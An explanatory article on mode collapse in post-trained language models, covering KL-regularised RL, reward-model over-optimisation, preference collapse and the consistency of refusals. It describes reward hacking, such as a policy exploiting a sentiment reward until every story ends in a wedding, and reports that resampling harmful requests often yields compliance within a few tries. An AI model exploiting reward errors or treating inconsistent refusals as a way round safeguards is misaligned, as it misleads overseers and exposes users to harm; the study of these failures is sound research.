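# What mode collapse means for the safety and alignment of language models

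## What mode collapse is and how training produces it

Mode collapse in a language model happens when the training that turns it from a text predictor into an assistant also narrows its outputs to a few kinds of response. When an assistant is asked the same open question many times, its answers will often share an opening, a structure and a conclusion, whereas the original text predictor would have given much more varied answers. The term comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator that tended to produce the same few sorts of picture. A "mode" is a peak in a probability distribution, and collapse means that nearly all the probability lies under one peak or a handful of them.

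The effect matters for AI safety because developers rely on the same training to make harmful behaviour rare. Knowing how a model produces text helps to show what the narrowing does and does not achieve.

### Sampling, temperature and entropy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt and the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

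$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $\pi$ the model. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it assigns to all possible responses. A single conversation is one sample from this distribution and reveals very little about the rest of it.

Temperature is a setting the user or developer chooses when sampling. A temperature of $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. If one token is four times as likely as another, a temperature of 0.5 makes it sixteen times as likely, and a temperature of 2 makes it only twice as likely. Near zero, the model almost always picks its most likely token. Temperature doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

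Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Using natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1.39 nats. If one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls to 0.17 nats. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of options, which is easier to interpret. It is 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) applies this to whole responses. It averages the entropy per token over a response and exponentiates the average to get the branching factor, the number of plausible next steps open to the model at a typical point.

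### What post-training optimises

A base model is trained only to predict text. Its training data come from many writers, so its output distribution is usually broad when the prompt is open-ended. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, commonly in several stages.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which comes first, developers collect prompts with target responses and train the model to make each target more likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that the ideal solution for a model free to take any form is to give the target response a probability of one. SFT therefore narrows the range of the model's responses by training it to imitate the targets, and the amount of narrowing depends a good deal on how similar the targets are.

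Later training stages use judgements of quality. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

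*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that when training only maximizes reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. The best policy collapses in this way even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

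$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It grows quickly when the trained model favours responses that the base model hardly ever gave, but it grows surprisingly little when the trained model drops responses. If the trained model kept only a tenth of the base model's probability mass, in unchanged proportions, and dropped the rest, the divergence would be $\log 10$, or about 2.3 nats.

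The training objective sets the expected reward $r$ against this penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a harder push towards reward. (Many papers use the same letter for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.) The best policy has a closed form, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Require the probabilities to sum to one, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, and set the result to zero. The new log-probability then equals the old log-probability plus $\beta$ times the reward plus a constant. Exponentiating and rescaling gives

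$$\pi^*_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y')}}$$

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each response by the exponential of beta times the reward, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. This shifts the base distribution towards responses with higher reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

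If the base model finds two responses equally likely and they earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better one gets 52% of their combined probability at $\beta = 1$ and 73% at $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 100$, the other response appears about once in 22,000 samples. The ratio between their probabilities depends only on the difference in reward, which the exponential magnifies. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a commonly used setting corresponds to $\beta = 1000$, where the same gap of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. On their account, diversity disappears when the optimiser succeeds, because the distribution that maximises the objective has one peak.

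Equal rewards do not restore variety either. When two correct answers both score 1, the tilt leaves the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the base model, however weak the penalty, so the unusual answer stays just as rare relative to the usual one. Because an exponential is never zero, any response the base model could give keeps some probability at any finite $\beta$, though it may be extremely small.

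In practice, training only approximates this solution. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) cautions that widely used algorithms optimise stand-ins for the objective. Some recipes also drop the penalty altogether. A finite network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then favours whichever reachable policy scores best, even if that policy is far narrower than the ideal. The penalty also often keeps the policy close to the model as it stood after SFT, and if that model has already lost variety, staying close to it does not restore what was lost.

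### Tokens, ideas and viewpoints

Researchers use "mode collapse" to describe at least three measurable changes in a language model: fewer tokens are likely to come next, its outputs contain fewer distinct ideas, and it favors one viewpoint by default. These changes often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

The drop in the number of plausible next tokens, called the branching factor, is the simplest effect to measure. Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama models and found branching factors two to five times lower after post-training. At the start of a response, the drop could reach a factor of ten, from 12 plausible next tokens to 1.2. The size of the drop depends on context, however. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a median entropy of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat responses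 and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. These texts differ in both authorship and chat format, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects, but it rules out a uniform sharpening of the model's predictions.

A model's wording can also stay varied while its ideas become repetitive. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which models continued the words "Once upon a time" and a second model labelled each story's location, genre, main character's name and other attributes. The labels varied much less for instruction-tuned models than for their base models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured wording and meaning separately in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. Across 15 tasks, the effective number of different meanings among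 16 responses fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. In one post-trained model, the variety of wording on a story-writing task more than tripled while the variety of meaning fell by more than half. A measurement of per-token entropy could easily miss this kind of change.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so losing it does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming benchmark, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. Researchers therefore need to check the quality of responses before concluding that a drop in diversity is harmful.

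A model may lean towards one viewpoint when the prompt specifies no perspective, which Dierking and colleagues call default collapse. They fine-tuned three models towards one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. Under SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all unseen questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The tilted distribution suggests how ordinary preference data could have a similar effect. A slight majority among annotators yields a small gap in reward, which a large $\beta$ turns into near-certainty that the model takes the majority's side. A model with a strong default may still be able to argue the other side when asked. This ability is called steerability and has to be tested separately.

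### The early dispute over the cause

The term "mode collapse" entered discussion of language models in 2022, when the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The post compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 repeatedly answered that there was no one answer, often with more than 99% probability on each token, while davinci's replies varied widely. When asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 also gave certain numbers far more often than others.

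Janus tested whether mode collapse was just a lower effective temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the text became incoherent, but it still followed the old template until the first nonsensical token appeared. The favoured token was so much more probable than all the others that flattening the distribution produced nonsense before it produced reasonable alternatives. Janus also edited responses partway through and found that the model often returned to nearly the same ending, and described such endings as attractors. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* later reported that changes to sampling or prompting were not enough to undo a related narrowing in book reviews and code.

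The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples rather than training it with reinforcement learning, and added a correction at the top. This ruled out the explanation in the original title but did not affect the observations.

In 2023 Conjecture, where janus had done the original work, published a follow-up that tried to reproduce the effect in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reported no consistent drop in entropy relative to the base model, and on some prompts the RLHF model had the higher entropy. The post suggested that the KL penalty might keep an RLHF model near its starting entropy, whereas plain fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. But the entropy comparison used only a handful of prompts, all asking for a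 random number, and the post acknowledged contrary evidence in OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. In a reply, the writer Gwern objected that a model can have high entropy at each token even if all its stories end in a wedding party. The later measurements of wording and meaning support his general point, but they cannot show whether text-davinci-003 had collapsed in this way.

Work from 2026 places much of the narrowing earlier in training than the original post assumed. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) finds that outputs are already very similar after SFT. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Karouzos and colleagues attribute a loss of 62% of the base model's semantic diversity to SFT and only 4% to DPO. In the general-purpose version, which was trained on more varied data, the losses were 38% and 23%. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model preserved 93% of the diversity,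 but with much lower accuracy.

Developers want some of this narrowing, since an assistant that refuses to help build a weapon in every sample is safer than one that refuses in most. But it is hard to tell whether unwanted behaviour has gone or has only become too rare for ordinary tests to find, and whether the remaining responses are good or merely ones that a flawed reward model scored highly. Widespread use makes these problems more serious, because copies of one narrowed model can fail on the same inputs. It is also unclear whether post-training has picked out one of the many characters a base model can imitate or changed tendencies that persist whichever character the model plays.

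## Collapse as a sign that a reward model has been over-optimised

A reward model learns what people prefer from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its scores are wrong. When developers train a language model against those scores, its responses usually improve at first. If the training goes on too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

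Optimising a model strongly for reward narrows its output distribution whether or not the reward is right. Over-optimised models often repeat themselves, but mode collapse alone doesn't show that the reward is bad, so other measurements are needed to tell.

### How true quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the rise and fall using OpenAI's GPT-3 models. Human labels are expensive, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and defined its score as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

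They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. The other was best-of-n selection, which leaves the weights alone: the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

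for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in the tilted distribution. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at the start and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation eats into the improvement.

Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is half what the initial slope would give. At twice that distance the gain is zero, and beyond it the responses are worse than the starting model's. For reinforcement learning the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, a divergence of about 6 nats. They then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, or about 10 nats, so its fit beyond 6 nats was a prediction.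 They doubt that the reinforcement learning formula holds close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting responses with high scores then raises both the true reward and the noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true reward. The proxy score overstates the improvement, but the true reward does not fall.

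Answer quality falls only if the reward model's error grows as the language model moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the language model will keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to errors of this kind.

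Proxies that were larger or trained on more data withstood optimisation better, though fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave hardly any benefit. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not over-optimise sooner.

The KL penalty, the usual safeguard, helped less than commonly believed. At a given divergence from the starting model, the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty only limited how far the model diverged, much as ending the training early would have done, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

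### What later work confirmed and revised

The hump appears even when there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They tested seven strengths of the KL penalty. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

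Quality rose and then fell under all three methods. With a loose penalty, it often peaked after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) over-optimised almost at once, while the largest (6.9 billion) showed little or no decline under IPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$, had a similar error, so the evidence for a rise and fall is much firmer than the evidence for the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

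Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. A developer has $M$ comparisons, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. If the policy, meaning the language model under training, may diverge by at most $K$ nats, its gain in true reward cannot exceed

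$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One term under the root is the limit set by the policy's divergence. A divergence of $K$ nats allows roughly as much selection as picking the best of $e^K$ samples. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average, so the expected gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which produces the straight-line rise in $d$ at the start of the earlier curves. The other term is the limit set by the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the developer has no evidence about any others. Once the policy has in effect picked the best of the relevant responses, diverging further brings no more expected gain.

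The rule applies to mode collapse because it limits how much narrowing a dataset can justify. The divergence should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the data don't support concentrating the output distribution beyond that. Collecting more data also helps only slowly. If the gain is strictly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

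Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 99.0% for $\log M$. A statistical test could not distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ for that proxy, but it favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the larger ones. They optimised by best-of-n selection and by reweighting sampled responses, so the rule still needs testing with reinforcement learning and human raters.

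### Why one error produces one repeated output

These curves describe only average quality, but the tilted distribution explains why an over-optimised model keeps producing the same thing. The proxy score is the true reward $r$ plus an error $e$, so the optimum multiplies the base model's probability for each response by both $\exp(\beta r)$ and $\exp(\beta e)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the push towards reward. Training therefore magnifies the reward model's mistakes as much as its correct judgements, and when $\beta$ is large, the response with the highest $r + e$ has nearly all the probability.

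In a well-known case at OpenAI, while the alignment researcher Paul Christiano worked there, researchers accidentally over-optimised a GPT model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The model's stories eventually led to a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding. The account is informal and includes no training curves, so nobody can place the model on the curves above.

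A likely explanation is that the sentiment model was weak and scored weddings higher than other happy events. Even a small bias of this sort is enough to cause the collapse. Suppose that one base-model story in 1,000 ends with a wedding and that the reward model scores such endings one unit too high. The share of stories that end with a wedding is then below three in 1,000 at $\beta = 1$ but about 96% at $\beta = 10$.

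The reward also depended on the mood of the text and not on whether the text suited the prompt, so one ending could earn a high reward whatever the prompt. In the collapse of text-davinci-002, by contrast, unrelated prompts tended to lead to different stock answers, as one would expect if the training had favoured responses that address the request. When a model gives the same content in reply to unrelated prompts, the reward probably depends on something that has little to do with the task.

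Nothing in standard RLHF counteracts collapse, because the reward model scores each response in isolation. A reader may enjoy one story about a wedding and tire of the tenth, but a score for a single story cannot reflect that. If one knock-knock joke scores slightly higher than every other, the model loses no reward by telling it to every user who asks for one.

### Looking for over-optimisation inside the models

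Developers of real assistants have no gold reward, so some researchers have looked for traces of over-optimisation in the models' internal activations. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward model that compresses each response into an internal representation before scoring it. The training objective favours information that helps predict which response people preferred and penalises any other information about the text. This should remove features, such as length, that merely accompany good answers.

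When a policy over-optimised, many of its responses showed up as outliers in the representation, which did not happen in ordinary reward models. Miao and colleagues measure how far the policy's responses have strayed with the Cluster Separation Index, and they suggest using it to decide when to stop training. In principle this is the right kind of signal, since a policy can narrow onto ordinary good answers without producing outliers. However, a developer needs this special kind of reward model to compute the index.

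Their simulations also repeated the earlier pattern with other models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter model to supply the gold reward. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the proxy score rose, and training became much less stable when the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising whether or not labels were flipped.

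In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) use internal activations to correct the reward model, not to warn of over-optimisation. Their method, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer activations into the reward model and updates a small part of it at every training step. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison of chat responses, rose from 30.2% under a standard reinforcement learning method to 38.2% with R2M. Responses became shorter on average, so padding does not explain the gain. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. When the researchers replaced the activations with random noise, the win rate fell to 26.4%.

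Huang and colleagues found that late in training, the policy's responses to a prompt grew so alike that the reward model often gave them nearly identical scores, which left little to learn from. They added a term to the reward model's training that spreads the scores apart. This carries some risk because their method, R2M, takes its new preference labels from the reward model's own highest and lowest scores. Without new human judgement, an error that the reward model makes consistently could survive every update.

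In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim a more direct link between collapse and hacking, in which a policy that starts reinforcement learning with low entropy exploits its reward model faster. They used DPO to train three versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with a different strength of penalty for moving away from the reference model. They then trained each version against a proxy reward, the average score of three small reward models, and used accuracy on school mathematics problems as the true reward. Their damage score adds up the amounts by which the rescaled proxy reward exceeded the true reward. It was 31.1 with the weakest penalty, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest.

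The paper's explanation is that a strong penalty reduces the policy's entropy, the reward models disagree about the resulting less varied responses, and training exploits the disagreement. The measurements do not support the first step. All three versions began with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82, and the entropy of the version with the strongest penalty rose slightly during reinforcement learning. The derivation in the appendix also shows entropy rising with the penalty, although the paper presents it as proof of the opposite.

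The design also has problems. Runs with a stronger penalty in the first stage also had a stronger one in the second, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of the starting policy. The damage score ignores steps where the gap was negative, which was most of training. With only three settings, the damage would line up in the predicted order by chance one time in six. If the damage scores are meaningful, they are evidence against using entropy as a warning sign, because they differ almost fivefold between policies with nearly the same entropy. Disagreement among the reward models rose with the damage, from 1.80 to 2.09, and may be a better warning sign.

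### Collapse under a correct reward

An example shows how far a distribution can narrow even when the reward model is correct. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B and that the base model gives each answer half the time. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference in reward between two answers equals the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first. The correct difference here is $\log(0.6/0.4) = \log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The tilted distribution then favours A by odds of $1.5^\beta$ to 1.

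| $\beta$ | Share of answer A | Entropy (nats) | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 0.67 | 51% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.54 | 53% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.09 | 55% |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers the policy's answer to the base model's, counting identical answers as half a win. At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the raters' split. At $\beta = 10$ it gives answer B less than once in 50 samples, although two raters in five prefer it. Researchers use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, in which the minority's view almost disappears. At the much higher $\beta$ that GX-Chen and colleagues criticise, B would never appear in practice.

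This is not over-optimisation by the definition used so far, because true reward rises all the way down the table. It arguably even serves users well when the prompt gives no clue to who is asking. A policy that always answers A gives 60% of people the answer they would have chosen. A policy that matches the 60/40 split does so for only 52%, because it picks between A and B without knowing which one the person prefers.

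Some narrowing is desirable. An assistant that assigns a claim an 80% probability of being true should reply "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four samples out of five and "no" in the fifth. Narrowing is harmful when different people would be better served by different answers and the prompt gives enough information to tell which answer each person needs, or when users need to see that opinion is divided.

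Setting $\beta$ to 1 would not generally preserve the split either. It works in the example only because the base model gives both answers equal probability. If the base model gave answer B 90% of the time, the tilted policy would still give it 86% of the time, even though most raters prefer A. One proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r}$ alone, which reproduces the 60/40 split whatever the base model's probabilities were. This remedy needs adapting for real text, because nonsensical strings vastly outnumber sensible ones and even a tiny probability for each of them adds up.

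### Which signals warn, and how early

Entropy often falls before other signs of over-optimisation appear, but it gives too many false alarms to serve as a diagnosis. In the example, it falls by almost 90% while raters' satisfaction rises. Much of the fall can also happen during supervised fine-tuning, before any reward model is used. Low entropy is a reason to inspect the responses, whose content is more informative.

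KL divergence is more useful to a team that has already mapped the curve for the same training method and reward model. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked at consistent divergences within a method, so a team can use the peak from one run to set a limit for the next. The limit does not carry over to other methods. Reinforcement learning diverged far more than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and Huang and colleagues' better-performing policies moved further from their starting points than the ordinary ones did. A small, targeted change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little divergence.

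Held-out judgements, from people or models whose ratings were not used to train the reward model, are the earliest signal that also identifies what has gone wrong. If the reward model's score climbs while independent judges see no improvement, the policy is exploiting the reward model's errors. This warning can come well before quality falls. Halfway to the peak of the best-of-n curve, where the KL divergence is only a quarter of its value at the peak, the gain is already a quarter below the curve's initial straight line. Judges who compare successive checkpoints could notice that slowdown, given enough comparisons.

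Anyone checking for over-optimisation would have to check often, since Rafailov and colleagues saw quality peak within a quarter of a pass through the data. In the same experiments, neither the training loss nor the model's accuracy at ranking preference pairs predicted how good its summaries were, though both are easier to measure than quality.

A team could also test the reward model before training starts, by running best-of-n selection on the starting model and having independent judges assess the winning responses. Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold scores was broadly similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The match was loose, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score, so the test is better at identifying a bad reward model than at predicting when a good one will fail. Rejecting a bad reward model early can also prevent wider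 misbehaviour, which a model can pick up when it learns to exploit its reward.

Independent judges have flaws too, and if they share the reward model's bias towards long or confident answers, they will approve the same errors. Gao and colleagues ruled out this problem by treating the gold scores as the truth, but real labels can differ from what people want. An overall win rate also won't reveal preference collapse, since it rises as the minority's answer disappears.

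A more targeted check is to sample from the base model or an early checkpoint the kinds of response that training has made rare, and have judges compare them blind with the one the policy now repeats. If the judges clearly favour the repeated response, the narrowing was probably intended. If they favour the discarded ones, the reward model was wrong. A split close to 60/40 in favour of the repeated response suggests that the reward model had the preference right, but optimisation was strong enough to make the policy give that response almost every time. Correcting the reward model would not bring the other responses back in that case.

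## Whether a narrowed model is easier to predict

The main safety argument for narrowing is that people can rely more on a model with fewer kinds of response. If an assistant refuses a dangerous request in every sample, a user can't get a different answer by asking again. Auditors also have less to check, and testers learn more from each sample because the next one will probably be similar.

Paul Christiano used the earlier example, an assistant that is 80% sure of a claim and says "probably" every time, in reply to early reports of mode collapse. He thought the lost randomness was mostly of no use to the person asking. But he doubted that text-davinci-002 was capable enough to put its uncertainty into words, and expected it to say "yes" every time. Its answers would then be perfectly consistent but give no sign that one in five was wrong.

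### Three meanings of "predictable"

A model is repeatable if it gives the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. It is stable if it behaves the same way on reworded prompts and on new prompts of the same kind. It is foreseeable if a person who has read a specification of its behaviour, such as the developer's published rules, can predict what it will do.

Mode collapse directly increases only repeatability. A model that always answers "yes" to one wording of a question and always "no" to another wording is repeatable but not stable. A model that refuses every request to discuss chess is both repeatable and stable, but nobody could predict the refusals from rules that never mention chess.

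### Where the variation goes

A simple identity shows how a model can become more repeatable without becoming more predictable overall. Take a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show, such as refusing. Let $p$ be the probability that the model shows it in response to a particular prompt, and let $m$ be the average of $p$ over all the prompts users send. If someone picks a prompt at random and samples one response, the behaviour appears with probability $m$, so its variance is $m(1-m)$. By the definitions of the average and the variance,

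$$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] = m - \mathbb{E}[p^2], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(p) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - m^2$$

Adding the two equations cancels $\mathbb{E}[p^2]$ and leaves

$$m(1-m) = \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

$\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]$ measures randomness within prompts, and it is zero when, on each prompt, the model either always or never shows the behaviour. $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ measures how much the probability varies between prompts. If training reduces the randomness within prompts but leaves $m$ unchanged, the variation between prompts must rise by the same amount.

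| Model | Average rate $m$ | Rate on each prompt | Within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 10% | 10% on every prompt | 0.09 | 0 |
| Narrowed, same average | 10% | 100% on one prompt in 10, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.09 |
| Narrowed, lower average | 1% | 100% on one prompt in 100, 0% on the rest | 0 | 0.0099 |

If a varied model and a narrowed model show a behaviour equally often on average across prompts, an observer who knows only that average is equally uncertain about the next response from either. The narrowed model is easier to predict only for someone who knows which prompts trigger the behaviour.

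Training usually lowers $m$ for unwanted behaviours, as in the last row. This is an improvement, because users meet the behaviour a tenth as often and both kinds of variation fall. But the few prompts that still trigger it may do so every time, and prompts this rare are easy to miss in testing.

Strong optimisation can make a model's responses vary less within each prompt and more between prompts, without changing the average. Suppose a base model refuses a borderline request half the time, however the user words it. The reward model scores refusal 0.1 higher than compliance under one wording and 0.1 lower under another. In the tilted distribution at $\beta = 1$, the model refuses 52% of the time under the first wording and 48% under the second. At $\beta = 100$, the same small differences in reward make it refuse almost always under the first and comply almost always under the second. The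 average refusal rate over the two wordings is still 50%.

Variation between prompts isn't bad in itself, since an assistant should refuse to explain how to build a bomb and agree to explain how to bake bread. Applying the same identity a second time separates the useful variation from the rest. If $q$ is the underlying request, whatever words the user chooses, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(p \mid q)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[p \mid q])$$

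The first term on the right comes from rewording the same request, and for most purposes it should be close to zero. The second term comes from differences in what users ask for, and a good specification would account for most of it.

### Resampling and rewording

Post-trained models' answers vary more than the term "collapse" implies, even in whether they refuse a request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four post-trained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got responses with different labels.

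Randomness in sampling explains much of this but not all of it. At a temperature of 1, 13% to 24% of requests changed label from seed to seed. At a temperature of zero, where the seed should make no difference, 5% to 12% still did. Larsen suspects that small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model are the cause. The labelling model also gave different labels to identical texts, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 changes at temperature zero for one of the four models. Many changes were mild, between refusal and partial compliance. Counting partial compliance as refusal cuts the average share of requests with mixed labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

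These inconsistencies matter because a user can try again. Among the requests that a model fully complied with at least once, the median expected number of attempts before it complied was two. More narrowing would help if it made the model refuse consistently. Larsen tested only fairly small models, and larger ones may be more consistent.

Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when sampling adds no randomness. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions using deterministic decoding, which is meant to give the same answer whenever a prompt is repeated. This brings the within-prompt term of the identity to roughly zero, so nearly all the remaining variation is between prompts. They generated paraphrases of each question and used two automatic checks to discard any that changed its meaning.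 Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that 92% to 98% had exactly the same meaning.

Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 percentage points, but results on individual questions changed far more. For up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results. On a set of hard factual questions, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across wordings. These averages were so close because the gains and losses almost cancelled out, even though the two results disagreed on 14% of the questions.

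The same cancelling could explain why other researchers find little sensitivity to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) presented models with dilemmas, such as one in which rain falls on both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put the living subject first. The average rate seems stable, but individual choices could still have changed with the wording, because the rate stays the same if equal numbers switch in each direction.

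Larger models tend to handle rewording better. Faghih and colleagues found this within the Qwen3 family, where step-by-step reasoning also helped, and *RoParQ* (2025) reports a similar trend with size across other models. It also reports that training smaller models to treat paraphrases alike brought them close to the consistency of much larger ones. Developers can therefore reduce instability across wordings directly, though ordinary post-training doesn't seem to remove it.

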